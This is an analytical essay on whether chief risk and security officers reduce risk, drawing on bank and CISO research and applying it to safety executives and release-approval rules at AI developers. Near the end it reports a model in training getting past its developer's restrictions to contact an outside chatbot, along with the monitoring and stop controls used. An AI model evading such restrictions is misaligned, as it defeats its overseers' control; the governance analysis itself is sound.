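The same research included 2017 interviews with the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees. They dealt with the CRO directly, often without the chief executive present, and appeared to be doing real work. They also said that regulatory business took up about half of their meetings. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, they rated how often they disagreed with management over risk policy at an average of 1.7. Managers may have learned to bring them sensible proposals, or the committees may have rarely challenged management. Committee chairs are also unlikely to tell an interviewer that their committee has little real influence.

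Lower risk may also be the wrong measure of a risk office's effectiveness. A bank earns money by taking risks, and a board that trusts its risk office may reasonably decide to take more of them. On this view, an effective risk office prevents risks that the bank doesn't understand or isn't paid enough to take, so the bank's total risk could go up or down. This is a reasonable defence of CROs whose banks did not become safer, but it would excuse almost any result unless researchers also measure what the banks gained from the risks they took.

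A bank can have every required risk-management post and still lose heavily. JPMorgan Chase lost $6 billion in 2012 through a flawed trading strategy run from London, although it had both a CRO and a board risk committee at the time (Bank Director, *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*, 2012).

### When the risk officer favours risk

The sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) argued that a powerful risk office could do harm. They examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell then worked, banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) were substantially more likely to make heavy use of options traded privately instead of on an exchange, swaps, and credit derivatives. A swap is an agreement to exchange one stream of payments for another, and a credit derivative pays out if a borrower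 defaults. These contracts can be hard to value and to get out of. Banks with a CRO did not make more use of futures and forwards, which are older and simpler contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date.

Pernell and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that CROs wanted their banks to use these derivatives. Risk managers had gained influence in the turbulent 1980s by promising to prevent disasters. In the boom of the 1990s, disasters seemed unlikely, and some banks wondered why they needed them. "As a result, CROs rebranded themselves," Pernell said in a press release carried by Newswise. They began to promise higher risk-adjusted returns, or more profit for each unit of risk.

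An officer with that aim sees unused room for risk as waste. If a bank could safely lose $10 billion and its investments put only $6 billion at risk, a traditional risk manager would be pleased with the $4 billion margin. A manager of risk-adjusted returns would want to use some of it to take more risk, and the new derivatives were a convenient way to do so. Both would be relying on the same estimate of what the bank could safely lose, and if the true figure was $7 billion, only the traditional manager's bank would survive a very bad year.

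After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, new laws and regulations in the early 2000s encouraged banks to show that they took risk seriously. Many did so by promoting their risk experts to executive rank. Dobbin argued in a talk described in UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015) that these officers advertised their ability to comply with the law while taking their banks to the edge of what was safe. In his account, the government unintentionally helped give more power to people who favoured taking more risk.

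Pernell and colleagues' second explanation is that once a bank had appointed a CRO, managers on the trading desks may have assumed that someone else was now watching for danger and paid less attention to the risks in their own trades. *The Hazards of Expert Control*, the article reporting the study, calls this "organizational licensing". The term extends to companies the psychological concept of "moral licensing", the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to behave badly afterwards.

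Licensing could make a bank riskier even if its CRO was diligent and had real authority. This would happen if the CRO caught fewer problems than the traders stopped catching. Suppose that traders used to catch 80 of every 100 bad trades. After the appointment they catch only 50, and the CRO catches 25 of the other 50. The bank now stops 75 bad trades instead of 80.

### How far the data separate the two explanations

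Both explanations predict that banks would hold more derivatives after appointing a CRO, so the increase alone doesn't favor either one. But only holdings of the newer contracts increased. If traders had simply become careless, they might have taken bigger positions in futures and forwards too, so the pattern fits better with officers promoting particular products. However, traders could also have become most careless where the rules were loosest, which would have produced the same pattern.

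If derivatives grew less at banks whose chief executives owned a lot of the shares, and so had more to lose from a failed gamble, those chief executives might have been restraining their CROs. But they might also have been watching the traders more closely.

Researchers would need evidence from inside the banks to separate the explanations, because figures on year-end holdings cannot do so. They could examine who proposed the trades, whether the CRO approved them, and how often desk managers rejected trades before and after the appointment. They could also compare CROs whose bonuses depended on profit with those whose bonuses did not. Licensing should occur under both, but a CRO with no interest in profit would have less reason to promote derivatives.

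A third explanation is self-selection, since a bank that planned to expand its derivatives business may have appointed a CRO to manage it. Ellul and Yerramilli's data give this some support, because banks with larger derivatives trading operations in one year tended to have stronger risk offices in the next. Derivatives are also an imperfect measure of risk, because a bank can use them to protect itself against losses as well as to gamble.

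Many Canadian banks also appointed CROs before the crisis, but they got into much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wondered whether Canadian CROs had different aims, or whether chief executives and investors there supervised them better.

CROs differed in how they saw their job. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study based on interviews at fifteen banks, found that some risk teams wanted to be an influential expert voice in important decisions, while others wanted to build risk into the bank's formal performance measures. A CRO of the second kind helps calculate which businesses earn enough for the risk they take, and can easily become partly responsible for increasing profit.

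### Security officers and breaches

Companies suffer break-ins far more often than banks collapse, which gives researchers more cases for judging whether chief information security officers (CISOs) reduce risk. But researchers can count only the breaches that someone discovers and reports. Because discovering breaches is part of a CISO's job, a company with a CISO may report more of them without suffering more.

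A good chief information security officer (CISO) can make a company safer while increasing the number of breaches it records. For example, a company might have ten break-ins a year and detect four. If a new CISO reduces the break-ins to seven but detects six, recorded breaches rise by half. A researcher who compared recorded breaches at companies with and without CISOs might wrongly conclude that CISOs cause breaches.

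Timing can mislead researchers in the opposite direction, by making a new officer look more effective than they are. Companies often create or strengthen the post after a serious attack, as Citicorp did when it hired the first chief information security officer. A quieter year would probably follow an unusually bad one whoever the company hired.

Researchers have mostly studied IT executives and board committees, which are easier to identify from public filings than CISOs. Juhee Kwon and colleagues reported in 2013 that companies with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to have a breach. Julia Higgs and colleagues reported in 2016 that companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach, although the difference shrank as the committee became established. This could be because new committees first uncover existing problems and later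 help prevent new ones, or because companies set up committees when they are already under attack.

Studies of hospitals come closer to explaining when security measures work. American hospitals must report large breaches of patient data, so they are less able to hide the ones they discover. Kwon and Eric Johnson found in 2014 that security investments made before a breach worked better than those made in response to one, and that voluntary investments worked better than those regulators required. A 2017 study of more than 5,000 hospitals by Corey Angst and colleagues distinguished hospitals that seemed to make real use of the technology they adopted from those that seemed to adopt it mainly for show. Buying more security did not by itself reduce breaches, but it helped more at hospitals that had made it part of how they worked.

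These findings are close to those on banks, but they concern security spending and technology and provide little evidence of what a CISO adds. A better test would use harms that a company can't hide or fail to notice, such as stolen customer records that turn up for sale. It could also measure how long intruders stayed in a company's systems before anyone found them. A good CISO should shorten that time even while recorded breaches are rising.

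### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Ellul and Yerramilli treated a chief credit officer with company-wide duties as a CRO, and by that definition every bank in their sample had one by 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues required the word "risk" in the title, and still found banks without a CRO in 2010. Ellul and Yerramilli asked whether a stronger office was better than a weaker one, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues asked whether having to create an office was better than not having one. Both findings can be right if a weak office achieves almost nothing. A bank that appoints a CRO only because the law requires it can pay the officer modestly and leave them out of important meetings.

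Weak CROs cannot be the whole explanation. In Pernell and colleagues' account, banks had promoted their CROs and listened to them, and the CROs used their influence to encourage more risk. A risk officer's influence therefore helps only if the officer is trying to prevent large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli's measure of the CRO's pay excludes shares and options, so it reflects the officer's standing but not whether the bank rewarded them for profit or for safety.

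The studies also measure different outcomes. A bank's shares can fall less on bad days even while it holds more derivatives, particularly if it uses some of them to hedge. A derivative may look harmless for years before it produces a loss, so a study can find higher risk in a bank's holdings well before investors notice it.

Voluntary adoption probably matters mainly because banks that wanted a risk committee were more likely to find knowledgeable members and pay attention to them. If so, a law could do better by requiring evidence of expertise and influence instead of just a title, though companies can fake that evidence too. The studies can't rule out the simpler possibility that these banks were already becoming more careful and would have become safer without a committee.

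The bank research as a whole suggests that having a CRO does not by itself reduce risk by much. It moderately supports the view that a senior CRO, together with an experienced and active board committee, somewhat reduces large losses. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid add that it may matter whether the CRO reports to the board or to the chief executive.

### What carries over to AI companies

Nobody could repeat these studies with frontier developers, because there are too few developers and the worst harms are too rare. Suppose there were twelve such companies, six with a strong risk executive and six without, and that the executive halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. Over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.6 at the companies with an executive and 1.2 at the others. Chance could easily reverse that difference, or there could be no catastrophes at all.

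Share prices would not help much either. Ellul and Yerramilli could use them because a bank's shareholders bear much of its losses, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company.

Researchers could instead count smaller incidents, such as models evading their safeguards or acting without permission. These counts would have the same problem as counts of breaches, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that hardly looks. A new risk executive who improves the monitoring could therefore make the company's record look worse. A chief executive who judged the risk office by the number of reported incidents would give it a reason to look less carefully.

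Self-selection would also make comparisons between AI companies hard to interpret. A developer whose leaders fear its models is more likely to create a powerful risk post, but would probably be more careful than others even without one. This would make the post look more effective than it is. A developer with the most capable models has more need of such a post and more opportunity to cause harm, which would make the post look less effective. With so few companies, nobody could tell which bias was stronger.

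The bank research is more useful as a guide to what could go wrong with the role. An AI risk executive could repeat the experience of the CROs who promised higher risk-adjusted returns. Colleagues who think safety slows the business will press the executive to show that the office adds value, and the easiest way to do that is to help models ship sooner. This can be useful, since a well-designed safeguard may allow a release that would otherwise be reckless. But an executive who takes pride in getting models released will find it harder to ask for a six-week delay. The danger is greater if much of the executive's pay is in company shares that gain value with each successful launch.

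The comparison with banks is imperfect here too, because a bank could at least estimate the return and risk of a trade in dollars, though it trusted the estimate too much. An AI risk executive who tried to maximise the benefit of a release for each unit of risk would have to invent most of the numbers, and people who wanted the release would have many chances to argue for lower estimates of the risk.

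Licensing may be harder to avoid, because it does not depend on the executive's motives. Researchers who know that a separate office will test a model before its release may test it less thoroughly themselves, or feel less responsible for an odd result. A company could check for this by counting the faults its researchers report on their own before and after the office opens. If that number falls while the office's tests keep finding as many faults, the researchers are probably looking less carefully.

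## Whether it matters whom the risk executive reports to

Besides a risk executive's pay, budget and tenure, the reporting line determines who hears their bad news first. An AI risk executive who reports to the head of research and wants six more weeks of testing has to ask the person whose model would be delayed. If the head of research says no, the chief executive may never learn of the request.

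### What a boss controls

Most security officers still answer to the head of IT, usually the chief information officer (CIO), the arrangement Steve Katz objected to. Zach Lewis, the CISO of a university in St. Louis, told CSO Online in *It’s time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026) that a CIO wants systems to stay available, while a CISO has to take them down to fix them. He imagined a CIO refusing an upgrade because it would affect the CIO's bonus. The two roles also conflict over money, because companies reward CIOs for savings and the risks a CISO finds often require new spending.

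A boss also decides which warnings to pass on. IANS's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) reports that at large companies, more than a third of director-level CISOs are at least three layers below the top executives. If the manager at each of three layers passes on four of every five serious warnings they receive, about half of the warnings get through. This can happen even if every manager is honest, since each may think that a particular warning can wait.

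Having the risk executive report directly to the chief executive avoids those layers but may leave a conflict of interest. An early draft of *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2010) suggested that chief executives mainly want growth, which raises their pay, prestige and power. Stock options give them another reason to take risks. A chief executive may therefore judge the same risk quite differently from a chief risk officer (CRO). If so, a CRO who reports to the board of directors should be able to restrain the bank more than one who reports to the chief executive.

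### Banks in the financial crisis

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) tested this by comparing how American banks had organised their risk management in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. The shares of the 372 banks in the full sample lost 38% on average. The study had details of the CRO's reporting line for only 85 of these banks, which were mostly larger and whose shares lost 26% on average.

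At seven of the 85 banks the CRO reported directly to the board, and at six the CRO reported to the chief executive. Of the other 72, some had no CRO and others had one who reported to another executive.

The seven banks whose CRO reported to the board returned 24 to 33 percentage points more than the 72, and the six whose CRO reported to the chief executive returned 28 to 37 points less. The estimates varied with which other features of the banks, such as size, capital and lending, the researchers took into account. If $100 invested in a bank with neither arrangement shrank to $74, then by the smallest estimates it would have shrunk to about $98 at a similar bank whose CRO reported to the board, and to about $46 at one whose CRO reported to the chief executive.

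Profits followed the same pattern. The 85 banks' combined profits for 2007 and 2008 averaged 11% of their equity at the end of 2006. In one version of the test, having a CRO who reported to the board was associated with a figure about 10 percentage points higher, and having one who reported to the chief executive with a figure about 17 points lower. The results for share returns also held after Aebi and colleagues controlled for how badly each bank had fared in the 1998 crisis, which partly answers the objection that the results only reflect some banks being more reckless. Having the CRO among the top executives made no detectable difference to returns.

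These effects are large, but they come from only 13 banks. If one of the six banks in the worst group had lost everything instead of falling to $74, the group's average would have been 12 points lower. Aebi and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of the reporting line from other differences between the banks, such as how cautious their boards were.

The reporting line alone also does not easily explain the six banks' poor results. If a chief executive ignores or silences a CRO, the bank should be no worse off than one without a CRO. Yet these six did worse than the 72, many of which had no CRO among their top executives. As with Pernell and colleagues' findings, CROs may have encouraged risk, traders may have become less careful, or risky banks may have been more likely to appoint a CRO.

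Share returns are only a rough measure of safety. A share can't fall below zero, so returns don't distinguish a bank that fails at little cost to anyone else from one that fails and needs a huge public rescue. Returns in a single crisis also leave out what caution costs in ordinary years. Aebi and colleagues warned that a powerful CRO might reduce a bank's profits during a boom, when shareholders would see rivals earning more.

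Their results also give reason to doubt that boards are always cautious. Banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. Aebi and colleagues suspected that boards had pushed banks towards risks that seemed good for shareholders at the time. A CRO who answers to the board gains little if the directors want as much risk as the chief executive does, or if they seldom meet. By the study's estimates, banks with a risk committee did better than banks without one only if the committee met about seven or more times a year, while the average committee met four times.

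### Where security officers report

The best current figures on chief information security officers (CISOs) come from a survey by the research and advisory firm IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search. Of the 662 CISOs who responded between April and November 2025, 64% reported into IT and 36% to business leaders (Hildreth, 2026, *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*). According to CSO Online, 11% reported to the chief executive, and 5% each to the chief financial officer, the chief risk officer and the company's lawyers.

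These shares have hardly moved. IANS's *Who Should the CISO Report To?* (2021) put the share reporting to a technical executive at 66% in 2020 and 69% in 2021. Titles have changed much faster. At companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share of CISOs with an executive-level title rose from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. Many of these officers got a higher title but kept the same kind of boss. TechTarget reports, however, that executive-level CISOs were three times as likely as director-level ones to report to a business leader.

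Many CISOs also have a secondary reporting line, or "dotted line". A CISO might answer to the CIO for daily work and also report to the chief executive or general counsel on serious risks. Hunt Scanlon's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (2026) quotes the survey's conclusion that dotted lines are often at least as important as direct ones. But the direct boss usually still controls the CISO's pay and dismissal, and a dotted line doesn't protect the CISO from that boss. In the survey, 91% of CISOs met the CIO or chief technology officer one-to-one at least monthly, but they tended to meet the chief executive only quarterly or when something came up.

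Surveys like this describe reporting arrangements without testing their effects, and their results do not always agree. *CISO Reporting Lines* (Cartwright, 2024) cites a US survey in which only 3% of CISOs reported to the chief executive. Artico also earns money by recruiting senior security staff, so it benefits if companies treat the CISO post as important.

A risk executive's direct line to the chief executive may not last. Karanja (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, examined companies that hired a CISO between 2010 and 2014. CISOs hired into a new post tended to report to the chief executive, while replacements tended to report to the CIO. The two groups worked at different companies, so this doesn't prove that the same post moved to a lower reporting level over time. But it fits what the recruiters told Hunt Scanlon, that some CISOs report to the chief executive only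 temporarily, for instance after a breach.

### Whether the line affects breaches or budgets

Academic evidence on this is thin. Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues found that security and internal audit departments got on better where the CISO reported independently of IT. Companies where the two departments got on better detected more security incidents and reported more weaknesses in their controls. This is encouraging if the weaknesses already existed and had gone unnoticed, but it doesn't show that these companies suffered fewer attacks.

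Gao (2023), in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, knew of no other earlier study of the question, and said the earlier one found fewer control weaknesses, although its abstract reports more. Gao's dissertation followed small, medium and large American companies outside the IT industry from 2016 to 2020. Companies whose executives talked more about security on calls with investors later had lower operating income, but this link largely disappeared where the CISO reported outside IT. Gao suggested that a boss outside IT is better at balancing security against the needs of the business.

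This is only indirect evidence, because the dissertation measured profit rather than breaches. It also depends on few cases, since fewer than 2% of the dissertation's observations came from companies whose CISO reported outside IT.

Security consultants are more confident. Forrester's *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs* asserts that CISOs who report to the chief executive run better programmes, though Forrester sells advice to CISOs. A post on the mailing list BreachExchange cited a 2014 industry survey in which companies whose CISO reported outside the CIO's office had less downtime and smaller financial losses. The post also quoted the analyst John Pescatore, who said there was "zero real-world correlation" between the reporting line and security.

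Nobody seems to have measured well how the reporting line affects the security budget. A CIO can cut that budget to pay for new systems. But IANS points out that IT departments have people experienced in managing large budgets and projects. A CISO who moves to the legal department may have to build that expertise from nothing.

What the risk executive's boss knows may matter as much as the boss's title. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, which covers breaches from 2005 to 2017, found fewer breaches at companies whose chief executive had IT expertise. A chief executive with that expertise can tell a serious warning from a routine one, no matter who delivers it.

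### Influence that no chart assigns

Anette Mikes spent years studying how risk officers in banks gain or lose influence. *From counting risk to making risk count* (2011) draws on two detailed case studies and 53 interviews at five other banks. Some risk departments trusted measurement and worked to extend it to more kinds of risk. Others doubted that the most important dangers could be measured, and gave top managers scenarios and expert opinions instead. Mikes found that risk officers actively extended or limited their own responsibilities, so their authority was partly of their own making.

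*How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) is a five-year study of two British banks, which it calls Saxon and Anglo. The two risk departments had similar influence on paper, but Saxon's took part in important decisions across the bank, while the work of Anglo's went largely unnoticed outside its own specialist areas.

Hall and his co-authors attributed much of a risk manager's influence to what they called toolmaking. A risk manager who only operates existing models remains a technician, but one who designs a new report or planning exercise, and keeps adjusting it as other managers use it, can put expert judgement into a form they understand. Those managers then start to consult both the tool and its maker when they make decisions. Personal contact with decision makers, which a reporting line could not supply, also mattered.

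Two banks are a small sample, and a risk department can be influential without making its bank safer. A risk officer can become popular by building tools that help traders do more business, as the CROs who promised higher risk-adjusted returns may have done. Because the two departments had similar formal standing, comparing them can show that formal standing isn't enough, but not that it is unnecessary. Saxon's risk managers might have achieved much less if they had worked for the head of trading.

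Aaron Painter, who runs the security company Nametag, holds a similar view. He told CSO Online that "org charts matter far less than influence", and that what counts is whether the company brings the CISO in early and listens. Albany CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that how well boards oversee security depends less on how often the CISO briefs them than on how deep the discussion goes and whether everyone knows who decides what.

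Influence based on expertise has its own danger, because listeners often cannot check what the expert tells them. Da Silva and Jensen (2022), in *Cyber security is a dark art*, interviewed 15 CISOs and six senior leaders, mostly at multinational companies based in Britain. They compared the CISO to a soothsayer, who interprets something frightening that others do not understand. The position is prestigious but precarious, because companies often blame the CISO when things go wrong. Da Silva and Jensen thought this led some CISOs to act in their own interest. A CISO might, for example, keep colleagues a little afraid to stay important. A board that hears directly from a risk executive would need some way to test what the executive says.

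An AI risk executive could gain influence in the way Hall and colleagues describe. Suppose the safety team builds a test that researchers can run overnight on each new version of a model, and researchers come to rely on it. The team would see a worrying result months before the planned release, when there is still time for six weeks of extra work. An executive who first sees the results a week before launch has to ask for a delay, however good their access to the board. But once researchers can run and interpret the test without help, they may stop inviting the safety team to discuss it.

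### Close enough to know, far enough to object

Separating a risk executive from the people who build the systems can do damage, as it did at Equifax, the American credit bureau that suffered a data breach in 2017. Krebs on Security (2018) quotes an account of the congressional report on the breach. About ten years earlier, the head of security had reported to the CIO, but the two did not get along, so Equifax moved security into the legal department. Both officers were later replaced, but the split remained. IT and security rarely communicated or coordinated, which left "gaping holes in the organization". After the breach, Equifax had its CISO report to the chief executive.

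Equifax's head of security was independent of the CIO, as critics of the usual arrangement recommend. But a security team can find a flaw and still need IT staff to fix it. Flavio Villanustre, a CISO at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, warned in CSO Online that moving CISOs under the general counsel or chief financial officer could backfire for this reason. An AI safety team would have the same difficulty if it worked under the lawyers, because it needs researchers to give it early versions of a model, explain odd results and change the training.

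A reporting line combines several powers that a company could separate, so the choice is less stark than it looks. An AI risk executive could work beside the researchers every day, attend their meetings and use their computers, while a board committee set the executive's pay and had to approve any dismissal or budget cut. The executive would still have to get on with the head of research, but the head of research could not punish them for objecting. Schuett's proposal that a CRO report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee allows for this. Dotted lines often let the executive talk to senior people but leave the executive's pay and job under the control of the person they may have to oppose.

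Splitting the reporting line has drawbacks. An executive with two bosses may get conflicting instructions, and may play one boss off against the other. Part-time directors also know little about an executive's daily work, so they may set the risk executive's pay on the chief executive's advice. The chief executive would then keep much of the control the split was meant to remove.

### Reporting lines at AI companies

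Frontier developers say more about their safety councils and procedures than about who employs, pays and can dismiss the people who lead safety work. For all six companies below, public sources do not make clear who sets the senior safety executive's pay or who could remove them.

OpenAI has explained who reports to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, but whom she reports to matters more in a dispute over a release. The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but that power does not give it control over Jain's job. If she reported to an executive responsible for research, she could still hesitate to take a concern to the committee.

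Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in October 2024. A co-founder is hard to dismiss, knows the models well and can easily get a meeting with the chief executive. But a chief science officer has a stake in the research succeeding, and a co-founder usually has a large stake in the company's value. In appointing Kaplan, Anthropic put closeness ahead of the separation that the European Union's Code of Practice favours.

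Google DeepMind said in April 2025 that Shane Legg, one of its co-founders, led a council on the safety of artificial general intelligence. That council worked with a second one, which reviewed projects and whose chairs included the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, and its president and its chief technology officer have led a council on responsible AI. Councils like these put safety questions in front of powerful people, much as a dotted reporting line does, but outsiders can't tell from them whether a safety executive who objected to a release would be objecting to their own boss. There is no clear public account of even this much for Meta and xAI.

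Outsiders would need to know four things about each company: who sets the safety executive's pay, who can cut the budget, who must agree to a dismissal, and whether the executive can meet the directors without the chief executive in the room. A company could publish all four without revealing anything about its models. The answers would show whether someone who wanted a release could punish the executive for opposing it, though they would not prove that the executive has influence.

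## Who can stop a release at AI companies

Frontier developers say little publicly about who pays and can dismiss their safety executives, but some have published their rules for approving a release. Anthropic requires one named officer to agree. At OpenAI, an internal group advises, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of directors can halt a release. Both companies slowed their own work in 2026, but their chief executives were also calling for caution, so outsiders have not yet seen either set of rules used to settle a real dispute.

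### Anthropic's joint approval

At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's models and explains whether the models' benefits justify those dangers. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans that depend on it. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees.

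The RSO also checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the safety work has enough resources, receives reports of violations and decides how to interpret unclear passages. For releases, the RSO has joint approval with the chief executive, the third of the five grades of authority, and Anthropic's policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

Read literally, the policy lets either person block a release, because both must approve it. The obvious way around an RSO's refusal is to appoint a different RSO. Anthropic promises to maintain the position, but the policy sets no limits on who can remove the RSO.

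If the chief executive released the model anyway, any employee could report a violation. Anthropic promises to investigate such reports, protect the people who make them, and promptly notify the board if a report is true and involves a material safety risk, but customers might already have the model by then. The policy has no step for taking a deadlock to the board before a release, though it doesn't prevent an RSO from asking the directors for help.

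Anthropic's board and the trust must both approve a release in one case, when the argument for it depends heavily on what rivals are doing. For example, Anthropic might admit that a model is dangerous but argue that releasing it would add little danger because competitors' models are already nearly as dangerous. Either body could then block the release by withholding approval. A chief executive who wants to avoid this extra scrutiny therefore has a reason to argue that the model is safe in itself, even when the comparison with rivals is the more honest argument.

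The RSO's position is weaker between Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with every model. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy spells out approval steps only for the full reports. If only Anthropic's staff are using the model, the analysis can appear up to 30 days after the company determines that the model poses significantly greater risks. An RSO who objected to this internal use would have to rely on a general duty to approve "relevant" decisions, perhaps without a finished assessment to support the objection.

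The RSO also has fewer fixed rules to enforce than before. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Anthropic withdrew that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It still promises to delay in narrower circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead in developing a model that could automate AI research and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. The RSO could once have told the chief executive that the policy forbade a release, but must now more often defend a personal judgement that the release is too dangerous.

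Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Under this process, a chief executive can't rewrite the policy alone just before a release.

### OpenAI's advisers and directors

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from across the company. It recommends the safeguards that a model needs under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the leadership's decisions.

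The advisory group can therefore only advise. The SSC can delay or halt a release, no executive has the authority to reverse that decision, and agreements with two states now support the committee's role. But its members are directors, who are less close to the work than an executive would be.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in what happens if nobody else acts after a safety objection. If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer refuses to approve a model, it stays unreleased. If OpenAI's advisory group asks for six more weeks and the leadership says no, the launch goes ahead unless the Safety and Security Committee steps in, and the directors might have only days to understand the failed tests.

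OpenAI also gives some power to people well below executive rank. The teams that respond to monitoring alerts can stop a training run, and the directors can stop a release. The advisory group between them can only make recommendations.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the decision to a new model, Astra, which was nearing the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

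The division of power looked much the same in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on the 18th, describes how the company handles a model from training to public release. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model passes through research, use by OpenAI's own staff and release to the public, with a safety review before each move. The advisory group may check the decisions at each stage, and the SSC oversees them. Because the group's check is optional, it protects less than a required one would, particularly when everyone is in a hurry.

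The review before staff use matters because a model used by staff can access the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI has a separate framework, written for Californian and European law, which it applies to only some internal uses.

The advisory group has the final word only when people disagree about whether OpenAI should publicly disclose a safety incident. Any employee can propose a disclosure. OpenAI kept the final decision on disputed releases with its leadership.

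### The other developers

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have been less clear about who could stop a release. The safety councils at Google DeepMind and Microsoft provide something close to an escalation process, but the companies have not said that the councils can withhold approval.

Meta and xAI are even harder to place because it is unclear which of their executives would object to a release. A company can also promise to stop a release under certain conditions without giving anyone the power to enforce the promise. If the chief executive decides whether those conditions are met, a risk executive can only advise.

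### How OpenAI slowed Astra

OpenAI's Astra, which had not taken part in the Hugging Face break-in, has the fullest public record of any model that a developer has slowed for safety reasons. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level for cyberattacks in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown that day. Earlier that week, OpenAI's technical staff had told a security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security, so part of the slowdown came before the announcement.

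OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), which describes the delay as possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks. Anyone inside OpenAI who was worried about Astra was therefore arguing about when and on what conditions to release it, like the risk executive in the example of the six-week delay.

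On 18 August OpenAI revealed that it had also paused some of its training. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI's framework had committed it to a pause once a model reached the Critical level, which suggests that the written rule had some effect. The rule also had an effect in June, when OpenAI tightened its controls as its models neared the highest level for biology, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. But the rule doesn't fully explain the training pause, because OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in as well as Astra's abilities.

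On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. It also declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released the model later that month but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get those abilities, and that OpenAI planned to extend access later to more people who defend computer systems.

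OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would block some legitimate work by businesses and public agencies trying to fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It also warned that its monitoring would sometimes interrupt harmless tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI found Astra safe enough to release 25 days after its first formal warning about the model. One would expect a delay of a few weeks followed by a restricted release whether a risk executive with real influence had bargained with people who wanted to launch, everyone had agreed from the beginning, or the company had mainly feared the embarrassment of a second break-in.

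OpenAI also set the threshold itself, decided that Astra had crossed it, and decided that its own safeguards were sufficient, all while it was rewriting the framework. The timing could reasonably raise suspicion, but OpenAI assessed Astra under the existing framework and gave it the worst rating available, when it could have waited for new rules that might have let it avoid that rating.

### Two pauses in training

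A pause in training can delay every release that depends on it, so a risk executive's power to order one matters almost as much as the power to block a launch. The two-week pause that OpenAI disclosed in August covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI kept many other tasks on hold until they met new security requirements, and it prioritized safety research. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

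OpenAI's next pause began after a model in training got past the company's restrictions on 20 September and contacted a public chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the staff on duty were expected to act within 30 minutes and were slow to use a power they already had. OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to decide to give the order.

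OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, quotes the company as saying, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The incident had proved this written assumption false, so a risk executive who wanted to stop the other runs could have cited that instead of relying on personal judgement.

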